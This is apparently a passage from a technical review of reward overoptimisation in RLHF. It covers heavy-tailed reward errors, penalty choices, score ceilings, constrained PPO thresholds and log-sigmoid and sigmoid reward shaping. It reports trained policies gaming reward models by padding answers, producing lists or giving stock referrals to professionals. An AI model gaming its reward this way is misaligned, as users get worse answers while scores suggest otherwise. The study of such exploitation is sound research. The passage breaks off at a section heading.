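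Correct and incorrect answers can differ in the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

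n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, this happens at about 260 responses. As n grows, best-of-n sampling helps at first and then increasingly picks wrong answers, although neither distribution has a heavy tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what correlation does when quality and error are jointly normal. For a high cut-off m, average quality is about

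m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They show that quality keeps rising if it varies more than the error does. The sign can change when the error varies more: with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of quality. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs. Average quality there sinks to its lowest possible value, well below the base level.

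If reward models have light-tailed errors, dependence between error and true quality may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but a chat model is a much more realistic base policy than one that generates random tokens.

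Sampling gives little information about the far end of a tail, so they also searched directly for token strings that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring string they found scored only about 2.2 and was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it 1% of the time would raise a policy's average score by less than 0.03 and move the policy 13.35 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n sampling would need more than a million candidates per prompt to move that far, but it would raise the average score much more.

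Newer reward models give similar results on ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Results differ on unusual text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single-token responses and found a long right tail, with a few tokens far above the rest.

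These tests cover the total score because nobody can observe the error separately. A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too. A model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so its scores are bounded. The theorem still matters in practice if the scores look heavy-tailed up to very large values, but the tested models show no sign of this on ordinary responses. The extreme case described by Kwa and colleagues therefore probably doesn't explain most of the reward hacking seen so far.

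### Changing the penalty

One response to heavy tails is to replace the KL penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so even an enormous ratio adds little if it applies to few outputs. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. For the policy in the first row of the table, the Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats, compared with 0.15 for KL, and it rises with t.

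In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared KL and Rényi penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They made the tails artificially heavy by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the gaps between high scores, the reverse of what a flattening curve does. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty weight at 1 and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence.

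### What a ceiling changes

A ceiling removes the upper tail of the scores without changing the penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, if all scores lie in a range of width w, a KL divergence of K nats can change their average by at most w · √(K/2). With a range of 10, the 0.0024 nats that raised the average by 15 points in the table could raise it by at most 0.35.

The limit has to apply to each response's score rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that passing the average reward through a sigmoid makes the problem worse, because a policy can push the average up to the flat part of the curve with a few extreme outputs. After that, it gains most by staying close to the base policy, so quality hardly improves.

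Bounding the scores rules out unlimited reward, but training can still favour outputs that the reward model overrates. The following calculation, with invented numbers, shows when this happens at the ideal optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which real training may not reach. For a given prompt, the base policy writes ordinary outputs with probability 0.899, good ones with probability 0.1 and bad ones with probability 0.001. The reward model scores ordinary outputs 0 and good ones 3, but wrongly scores bad ones 10.

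With β = 1 and no ceiling, multiplying each base probability by exp(score / β) gives weights of 0.899, 0.1 · exp(3) = 2.01 and 0.001 · exp(10) = 22.03, so bad outputs make up 88% of the total. The other rows of the table show the same calculation with different ceilings and a weaker penalty.

| Penalty weight β | Ceiling | Ordinary | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.6% | 8.1% | 88.3% |
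| 1 | 6 | 27.2% | 60.7% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 30.7% | 68.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 76.6% | 23.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Without a ceiling, the policy ends up producing fewer good outputs than it did at the start, even with the KL penalty. The penalty for moving entirely to outputs with a base probability of 0.001 is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and a score of 10 more than offsets it.

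A ceiling of 3 works because it stops the bad outputs from scoring higher than the good ones. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, states that at the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs is their ratio in the base policy times exp(score difference / β). Two outputs tied at the ceiling have a score difference of zero, so they keep their base ratio. Good outputs were 100 times as common as bad ones in the base policy, and they remain 100 times as common however weak the penalty becomes.

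A ceiling of 6 leaves the bad outputs a lead of 3 points. Bad outputs become more likely than good ones once their lead exceeds β · log 100, or about 4.6β. A lead of 3 is too small for this when β = 1, but it is enough when β is below about 0.65, and at β = 0.1 nearly all outputs are bad. A ceiling set too high therefore protects the policy only while the penalty is strong.

With a ceiling of 1, good outputs have too little advantage over ordinary ones. In this example, weakening the penalty to β = 1/3 fixes the problem and gives exactly the same policy as a ceiling of 3 with β = 1. This would not be enough if the base policy also wrote mediocre outputs that score 1. The ceiling would give good outputs the same score as these, and no choice of β could then raise the probability of good outputs relative to mediocre ones.

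A ceiling thus helps if good outputs reach it and the base policy rarely produces bad outputs that do. The second condition covers every overrated output that scores at or above the ceiling, including those with modest scoring errors. Suppose that 5% of the base policy's outputs are padded with needless text and wrongly score 3, while 10% are good and also score 3. With a ceiling of 3, about one in three of the outputs at the ceiling is padded, and weakening the penalty never reduces that share. Raising the ceiling doesn't help either, because the padded and good outputs have the same score even without a ceiling.

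A ceiling can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true goal is profit. If engineers clip its rewards to a narrow range, it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one, or an enormous gain to a good one.

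## Stopping each score at the point where it ceases to be useful

A cap on a score protects a policy only if it is set at the right value. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, measured this value. They trained policies on a score, recorded the score at which true quality stopped rising, and called it the proxy point. They then trained new policies to reach the proxy point and stay there.

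### Two scores and a stand-in for quality

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and its task was to write the next line in transcripts of everyday conversations. The reward combined two scores that compare the policy's line with the one in the transcript. METEOR, a formula from machine translation, measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a learned classifier assigns both lines the same type, such as "question", and 0 otherwise.

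Engineers often build a reward from several components because they can retrain or replace one without changing the others. They usually add the component scores with fixed weights. But the scores may stop tracking quality at different points in training, so there may be no good time to stop training on the sum.

Moskovitz and colleagues measured true quality by averaging six other automatic measures, three of word overlap with the transcript and three of the output's variety and length. They wanted a measure that would rise and then fall under training on either score, and did not try to imitate human judgement. In one sample conversation, a patient has described a sore throat and a doctor has proposed an examination. One policy replied "What is your name?" followed by "Moth" twice, and received 0.60 for quality. The best-rated reply received 0.70, although it asked about a fever when it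 was the patient's turn to speak. The experiment can show whether a method holds scores at chosen values, but it is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

### Why correlated scores move the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues first trained PPO on each score alone, with five runs per score and no KL penalty. In both cases, measured quality rose and then fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues. The score's value at the peak is its proxy point when it is optimized alone.

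These separate points can mislead, because training on one score usually changes the other too. Suppose that quality is (2x − x²) + (2y − y²), where x and y are the two scores, so quality is highest at x = y = 1. If training raises y by half a unit for each unit of x, quality is 3x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 1.2, because between x = 1 and x = 1.2 the gain from y outweighs the harm from raising x too far. If training instead lowers y by half a unit for each unit of x, quality peaks at x = 0.4, which is much too early.

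Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores. Predicted quality was highest at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, a combination that none of the runs had reached. In the later experiments, these joint thresholds produced better policies than the two thresholds found separately.

### Weights that shrink and reverse

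The most successful version of the method, called ξ-PPO, does not maximise either score. It looks for the policy closest to the base policy whose average scores equal the thresholds:

maximise −KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to: average of rᵢ = θᵢ for each score i,

where θᵢ is the threshold for score rᵢ. To enforce the thresholds, each score gets a weight λᵢ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which changes throughout training. In its simplest form the rule is

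new λᵢ = old λᵢ + η · (θᵢ − average of rᵢ),

where η is a small step size. While the average is below the threshold, the weight grows. Once the average passes the threshold, the weight shrinks, and if the average stays too high the weight turns negative. The policy then earns reward by lowering the score.

The weights on METEOR and intent can become unstable if they are unbounded, so Moskovitz and colleagues squeezed each one into the range −1 to 1. They set the weight on closeness to the base policy to 2 minus the sum of the other two. For example, if METEOR has a weight of −0.3 and intent a weight of 0.8, closeness gets 1.5.

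Other researchers use the same method to limit harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a limit. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter model, the weight rose while the policy exceeded the harm limit and fell once the policy met it. The limit here is the amount of harm the engineers will accept, whereas a proxy point is where a score stops being informative.

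### How this differs from a ceiling

A plain ceiling removes the reward for going higher, but it never pushes a score back down. It also applies to each response, whereas the multipliers act on the average. For example, the intent score is 0 or 1 for each reply, so a threshold of 0.48 means that 48% of replies should match the type of the human one. A ceiling of 0.48 on each reply would turn every 1 into 0.48 and leave every 0 unchanged, so the policy would still earn more reward by matching more often, up to 100%.

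When there is only one score, controlling its average does not correct for overrated responses. Once the weights settle, the ideal policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂), where each λ is now the score's weight relative to the weight on closeness to the base policy. With a single score, this is the solution of the ordinary KL-penalised objective with β = 1/λ, so the threshold only sets the penalty weight.

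In the earlier example, where ordinary, good and bad outputs score 0, 3 and 10, the multiplier settles at 0.5 to hold the average score at 1.89. The policy then writes good outputs 30% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, and the bad ones account for more than half of the average score. If each score were capped at 3 instead, bad outputs would stay a hundred times rarer than good ones. A limit on the average is therefore better at balancing several scores than at stopping rare, extreme errors. The dialogue experiment contained no such errors because neither of its scores can exceed 1.

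### Results against plain PPO

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of training, with five runs of 128,000 steps for each.

| Method | What the policy learns to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the scores, with a KL penalty | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the thresholds, with fixed weights | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
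| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each score at or below its threshold | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO; weights oscillated |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the base policy, with each score at or above its threshold | Close second; intent overshot |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the base policy, with each score equal to its threshold | Best by a small margin |

Plain PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from ten tuning runs, the same number used to find the thresholds, so the comparison was fair in its use of computing. The differences were modest, with measured quality between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 for all five methods. Still, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did best during training as well as at its end, which suggests that stopping plain PPO early would not have closed the gap.

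The two weaker threshold methods failed for different reasons. PPO-SAT also aims at the proxy points, but someone still has to choose its fixed weights. All-PPO's objective contradicts itself because it rewards the policy for raising the same scores that its limits hold down. μ-PPO had only a lower limit on intent, so nothing pushed the score back down when it rose past its proxy point. This overshoot supports the case for negative weights.

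To test the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues lowered and raised them by 10%. Lower thresholds made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Higher ones led the policy to ignore the KL term and push both scores past the point where they were useful. These changes were large, however. The curve used to find the proxy point for intent covers only scores from about 0.44 to 0.50, so the altered thresholds of 0.43 and 0.53 fall outside it. The test therefore shows that badly misplaced thresholds do harm, but not how precise they need to be.

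When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO did better than plain PPO, whose fixed weights had been right only for the original training length. But one of the three long ξ-PPO runs became unstable at about twice the original length. Its METEOR score dropped below the threshold, and its quality fell too.

Theory allows for this because the usual guarantee covers the average of all the policies during training, not the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that nobody can average the parameters of a large model this way, and proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the moving weights and seeks a guarantee for the final policy.

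### Searching for the thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during training. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only measurements of quality, not gradients. With two scores, it keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair in turn, and an evaluation measures the quality there. The method then replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the far side of the other two. If the new pair is the best so far, the search goes further in that direction, and if it is poor, the triangle shrinks.

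The search reached higher quality than plain PPO and took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for PPO including its tuning runs. The first triangle of threshold pairs had to lie near the base policy's scores, because otherwise the search proposed pairs that no policy could reach. The search also had to be limited to spending at most an eighth of the run on any one pair. Some searches ended on a lower peak of the surface, and one passed through a region of high quality without taking a measurement there. The range of reachable thresholds was also narrow, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

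A further test added BLEU, another measure of word overlap, as a third score. The search again beat plain PPO, using a third of the training steps. But BLEU is also one of the six measures that define quality in this study, so both methods were trained on part of their own evaluation.

### Paying for the thresholds

Every version of the method needs measurements of true quality, which were scarce to begin with. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest pausing training occasionally to get them from human judges or another AI model. In their experiment, the measurements took almost no effort because a program computed them.

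The fitted surface used 20 measurements per run, and it kept its basic shape with 10 and even with 5. Ten runs with 5 measurements each would need 50 measurements. If each were a win rate from 400 human comparisons, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the total would be 20,000 comparisons, comparable to the whole comparison stage of InstructGPT. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints from one ordinary run, with 400 comparisons per checkpoint, would take 8,000.

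Using the comparisons to find thresholds might still be worthwhile, because adding 20,000 comparisons to a reward model that already has 30,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 2%, according to the rule of Aouad and colleagues. The Atari experiments suggest that retraining the reward model on the policy's newest responses could do more. Moskovitz and colleagues did not compare these uses of the same labels. They also did not test whether thresholds found for one base policy suit another. If they do, one set of comparisons could serve many runs.

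### One learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reran ξ-PPO in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 comparisons. Dai and colleagues fitted proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters to these labels and used them to train Alpaca-7B, a chat model. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score peaked, and took the most cautious of the resulting thresholds.

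The method held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, and more than under any other method compared. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins.

In principle, only one policy is closest to the base policy at a given average score, so a run that had settled there would have a steady gold score. The changing gold score suggests that these runs never settled. The weighting may have contributed, because with one score the KL penalty has a weight of 1 − λ, which drops to zero when λ reaches its upper limit of 1. A policy that takes a long time to reach the threshold can therefore spend much of that time training with no KL penalty and end up far from the base policy.

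Dai and colleagues also measured how much less reliable the proxy is on unfamiliar responses. They split the responses from a plain PPO run by whether they contained any token that was extremely unlikely in its context, judging by the reward model's training data. When responses were compared with the base policy's, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time for responses without such tokens and 58.1% for responses with them. The share of responses with such tokens grew during training. In two repeat runs, the gaps in agreement were about 9 and 16 percentage points.

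Dai and colleagues' own method penalises such tokens directly and leaves the score of familiar responses unchanged. It reached the highest gold score with all three proxies. The rerun was not a neutral test of ξ-PPO, because Dai and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and had replaced its smooth limit on the multiplier with a hard one. The rerun also used only one score, so ξ-PPO had no scores to balance against each other.

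## Log-sigmoid rewards for helpful and harmless dialogue

Moskovitz and colleagues had to measure true quality to find where each score stops being useful. The log-sigmoid reward does not require this, because the point where it flattens depends only on the reward model's score for a reference response. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Zihao Wang and colleagues derive this reward from a definition of a good response and test it on a chat model meant to be both helpful and harmless.

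### From a definition of "good" to a reward

The derivation starts from what training should produce: a policy that writes what the base policy would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives response y to prompt x the probability

π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x).

Suppose the base policy writes response A 60% of the time and response B 40%. Suppose also that A has a 20% chance of being good and B has an 80% chance. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the new policy writes A 27% of the time and B 73%.

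Raising P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β controls how strict the selection is. With β = 0.5, B's share rises to 91%. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, except that it multiplies each base probability by exp(u / β), where u is the reward. The two policies are identical if

u = log P(good | x, y).

A reward model fitted to comparisons estimates only the chance that one response beats another. Zihao Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model puts that chance at σ(r − r₀), so

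u = log σ(r − r₀).

If people had labelled single responses as good or bad, the reward model could estimate P(good | x, y) directly, and the formula would not need a reference.

### Why the reference score comes off first

Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This constant matters once a nonlinear function such as the log-sigmoid is applied to the scores. Suppose two responses score −1 and 1. Their log-sigmoids differ by 1. If both scores were 6 higher, the difference would be 0.006, and if both were 6 lower, it would be 1.99. Subtracting r₀ removes the constant, because r₀ includes the same constant.

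An ablation on the helpfulness task supports this. Subtracting the reference score alone gave the same results as the raw score, because subtraction leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met the same problem when they combined several reward models by taking the median or lowest score, which is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant. To fix this, they added a term to the reward model's training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

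### Choosing the reference

If the reference is too low, the policy stops improving early. If it is too high, every response lies on the nearly straight part of the curve, and training works much as it would with the raw score. Zihao Wang and colleagues recommend a good reference response that the policy can achieve and that falls where the reward model is still informative.

For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the standard, since a refusal is about as harmless as a response needs to be. Refusals aren't a suitable standard for helpfulness, so for that they used the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on each prompt. To estimate it, they drew 64 responses to each prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. They assumed the scores were normally distributed, which puts the 85th percentile about 1.04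 standard deviations above the mean.

Subtracting a reference corrects for a prompt whose scores are all too high, but not for one whose scores are too spread out. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) plots the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against their ranks, and the relation differs from prompt to prompt. The paper replaces a response's score with the share of 100 base-policy responses that it outscores. Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change this share, which reaches its maximum once a response outscores all 100. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the resulting policies won more often at a given KL divergence than policies trained on the raw score. *InfAlign* does not compare the method with the log-sigmoid.

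### What another point of score is worth

The slope of the log-sigmoid at any score is 1 − σ(r − r₀), which is the chance that the reference would be preferred. The slope is about 0.98 four points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and about 0.02 four points above it.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A human would hardly notice the difference. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten, compared with the base policy. With the log-sigmoid, the ratio is multiplied by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01.

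The experiments used weaker penalties, which enlarge both factors. At the lowest penalty weight used for helpfulness with each reward, the optimal policy would favour the second response by a factor of about 250 billion under the raw score and 1.6 under the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid still strongly favours better responses when scores are closer to the reference's. At its lowest weight, 0.02, the optimal policy would raise the probability of a response that beats the reference 99% of the time, relative to one that beats it 90% of the time, by a factor of about 107.

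The log-sigmoid reward can never exceed zero, but it has no lower limit. If the reward model wrongly gives a good response a very low score, the policy therefore avoids that response almost as strongly as it would under the raw score.

### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

In a weighted sum of raw scores, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. The log-sigmoid turns each score into the logarithm of a probability, so adding two transformed scores gives the logarithm of the product of their probabilities. If the two judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good on both counts, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

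The following table is based on the example that Zihao Wang and colleagues give, with raw scores measured from each reference.

| Response | Beats the helpfulness reference | Beats the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw scores | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Harmless but less helpful | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 44.6% |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them favours neither response, but the sum of log-sigmoids favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

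The independence assumption allows helpful responses to be more harmful overall, but it requires that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment of helpfulness carries no information about the judgment of harmlessness. This could fail if some raters think a question about drug doses comes from a nurse and others think it comes from an addict, because what a rater believes about the asker would affect both judgments.

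In the example, the conclusion holds however the two verdicts depend on each other. Two events with a probability of 90% each must occur together at least 80% of the time, while the second response can be good on both counts at most 45% of the time. The ranking is less certain when the products are closer. A response at 55% and 95% has a product of 52%, which ranks it above a response at 70% on both properties, whose product is 49%. But the lower-ranked response's true chance of being good on both counts could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the verdicts are related.

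Combining rewards with an AND also reflects a choice about values. Balashankar and colleagues object that it heavily penalises weakness on any one property, which is wrong for engineers who would accept slightly less of one property for much more of another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also transforms each reward before adding them, but uses a different curve, based on the Inada conditions from economics. These conditions describe a person who gains a great deal from the first units of a good and almost nothing from the last. Models trained with this transformation were rated more helpful and less harmful than models trained without it.

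The sum of log-sigmoids has no weights to tune, so the reference values balance helpfulness against harmlessness instead. Lowering the reference value for one makes its reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

### Training at matched KL divergence

The experiment used Anthropic's public dialogue data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each set was used to train a reward model, and the other half supplied prompts for reinforcement learning. The reward models were T5-base models with 220 million parameters. In a separate study with the same helpfulness data, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models of this size matched the human choice in 66.7% of held-out comparisons. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model that was first trained to imitate the preferred responses in the helpfulness data.

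Zihao Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 20,000 steps each, long enough for every run to settle. They repeated this with several penalty weights, from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw helpfulness score and from 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid needed smaller weights to reach the same KL divergence. Because they compared policies at similar divergences, a stronger effective penalty can't explain the results.

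Two models judged the policies:

- T5-XXL, a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data, counted a helpfulness win if a response scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses. For harmlessness the bar was the 95th percentile. The base policy itself would therefore win about 15% and 5% of the time.
- PaLM-2 Medium, which had no training on these comparisons, read a response from the trained policy and one from the base policy and chose the better. It judged each pair in both orders, eight times per order, and the majority decided. The base policy would win 50% of the time.

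The results are curves of win rate against KL divergence, with no overall win rate. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the log-sigmoid policies won more often than the raw-score policies under both judges and at every divergence tested.

For the combined goal, a response counted as a win only if T5-XXL scored it above the base policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The raw-score baseline used the best of nine weightings, which put a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. The log-sigmoid policies did better at low KL divergence, where reward hacking had hardly begun, so the gain there probably comes from combining the rewards as a logical AND. At high divergence, the raw-score policies deteriorated and the gap became much wider. In a later test on a different model, reported in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the log-sigmoid did not prevent the decline.

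Best-of-n sampling isolates the effect of combining rewards as a logical AND from the effects of training. With a single reward, the log-sigmoid can't change which response scores highest. With two rewards it can, because adding the transformed scores may rank responses differently than adding the raw ones. When the best of up to 191 responses was chosen, a KL divergence of at most 4.3 nats from the original distribution, the sum of log-sigmoids again produced more wins than the weighted sum of raw scores.

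The weighted sum also made reward hacking worse than either reward did alone. The policy learned to write responses with very high harmlessness scores, then exploited the helpfulness model even more to keep its helpfulness score up. With log-sigmoids, pushing the harmlessness score that high adds little reward.

### Lists and referrals to professionals

Some signs of hacking can be counted without a judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained for helpfulness turn their answers into lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training the share rose to roughly 50% for several reward models. Averaging five reward models did not help, because they all overrated lists.

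For harmlessness, Zihao Wang and colleagues examined a raw-score policy about 14 nats from the base policy. It gave nearly the same reply to different questions, advising the user to talk to a therapist, a doctor, a lawyer or the police. They also counted how often each policy's responses used lists and how often they mentioned such professions. Both were much rarer in log-sigmoid policies at comparable divergence from the base policy.

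This is the most direct evidence that the log-sigmoid reduces exploitation, but both bad habits were identified in policies trained on the raw score, the referral habit in one policy and the list habit in earlier ones. Counting these two habits would not reveal a different bad habit in a log-sigmoid policy.

They also report that, at matched KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policies produced fewer responses with very high proxy scores and fewer with very low ones. This is to be expected from the shape of the curve even if the high scores were deserved, so a comparison between the two reward models is more informative. T5-XXL gave lower scores than T5-base to the responses that T5-base scored highest, but the gap was smaller when the policy had trained on the log-sigmoid.

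### What the two judges can show

T5-XXL learned from the same human choices as the reward models it was evaluating, so it probably shares some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared it with a prompted PaLM-2 model and found that PaLM-2 detected more reward hacking. The win rates from T5-XXL may therefore be too high. But shared errors should give the biggest advantage to the policy that exploits them most, so they are unlikely to explain the log-sigmoid's lead.

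A bigger concern is that the definition of a win favors the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid trains the policy to beat the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores, and the T5-XXL test for helpfulness counts how often it does. Training on the raw score aims for a high average, which the test doesn't measure. The combined test has the same bias because it requires success on both properties, which the weighted sum wasn't meant to guarantee. Zihao Wang and colleagues say that other percentiles gave consistent results for the single rewards. PaLM-2's comparisons of each response with a random one from the base policy provide a partly independent check.

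Balashankar and colleagues fitted a PaLM-2 model of the same size to this kind of data, which gives an estimate of such a judge's accuracy. Their model agreed with the human choice on 77.7% of helpfulness comparisons and 77.0% of harmlessness comparisons, about as often as people agree with one another. If a judge made mistakes at random on 23% of pairs, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 61%, and one of 80% as 66%. Random mistakes thus shrink the measured differences between policies without changing their ranking.

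Mistakes that favour a particular style could reverse the ranking, and agreement on ordinary responses does little to rule them out. No people rated the trained policies in this experiment. The two judges' results suggest that the log-sigmoid policies probably exploited T5-base less, but they can't show how much better a user would find the answers.

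## Eight treatments of the reward compared on one chat model

The log-sigmoid beat the raw score in its first test, but that test included no other form of shaping. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, first published in February 2025, Jiayi Fu and colleagues trained one chat model under eight treatments of the reward, and once with none. Five treatments reshape the score and three change the reward model. Fu and colleagues proposed one of the eight, the sigmoid method Preference as Reward.

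### The common setup

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Fu and colleagues dropped long examples and those without a clear preference, which left about 33,000 comparisons. They trained Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses to make the base policy. The reward model started from the same Gemma model and scored the preferred response higher in about 70% of test comparisons. They then trained the policy with PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts) and evaluated ten checkpoints along the way.

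The judge, the large language model DeepSeek-V3, compared each policy's responses with the base policy's, in both orders, on a test set of at most 256 prompts. It also scored the policies on two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses. The opponent here was the base policy, so 50% means no change. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

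Fu and colleagues made reward hacking likely by tuning the training settings so that the proxy reward would keep growing and by setting the KL penalty weight at only 0.005. At that weight, one extra point of score offsets the penalty for 200 nats of KL divergence. The comparison therefore shows what each treatment does when little else restrains the policy, although all the runs, including the untreated one, had a deduction for responses above a maximum length.

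### Preference as Reward

The method scores each response against M responses to the same prompt from the base policy:

shaped reward = average over the M references of σ(r − r_ref).

Each term is the estimated probability that the response beats that reference, so the average is an estimated win rate against the base policy. If a response scores 3 and three references score 0, 2 and 4, the terms are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, and the shaped reward is 0.65. If the response's score rises from 3 to 8, the shaped reward rises to 0.99, and it cannot exceed 1 at any score.

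Fu and colleagues argue that a good shaping function should bound the reward and make it rise quickly at first, then level off. The bound is meant to help PPO's critic, which learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If the critic predicts 2 and the response scores 12, the squared error is 100. If rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, the prediction is off by at most 1. Fu and colleagues expect large errors to destabilise the critic and, through the advantages, to change the policy too aggressively. In their runs, the critic's loss was steadier with the sigmoid than with the raw score.

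They support this with a bound on the variance of the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards that the critic tries to predict:

variance of return ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.999 the bound is a million, and without discounting it is infinite, so it says little about training on language, where γ is usually at or near 1. The bound is loose because it allows every token to earn a reward of up to 1, whereas only the last token receives the score. A simpler argument gives a much tighter result: any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The KL charges add some variance that neither calculation covers.

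According to a further theorem, the sigmoid gives the policy updates the lowest variance among smooth curves that rise from 0 to 1 and equal 1/2 at zero. The proof is based on minimising the average of f(z)² for a normally distributed z, but the sigmoid does not minimise it, since the average is 0.293 for σ(z) and 0.264 for the flatter curve σ(z/2). Flattening the curve reduces both the variance and the learning signal, so the evidence for the sigmoid has to come from the experiments.

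### Results after one epoch

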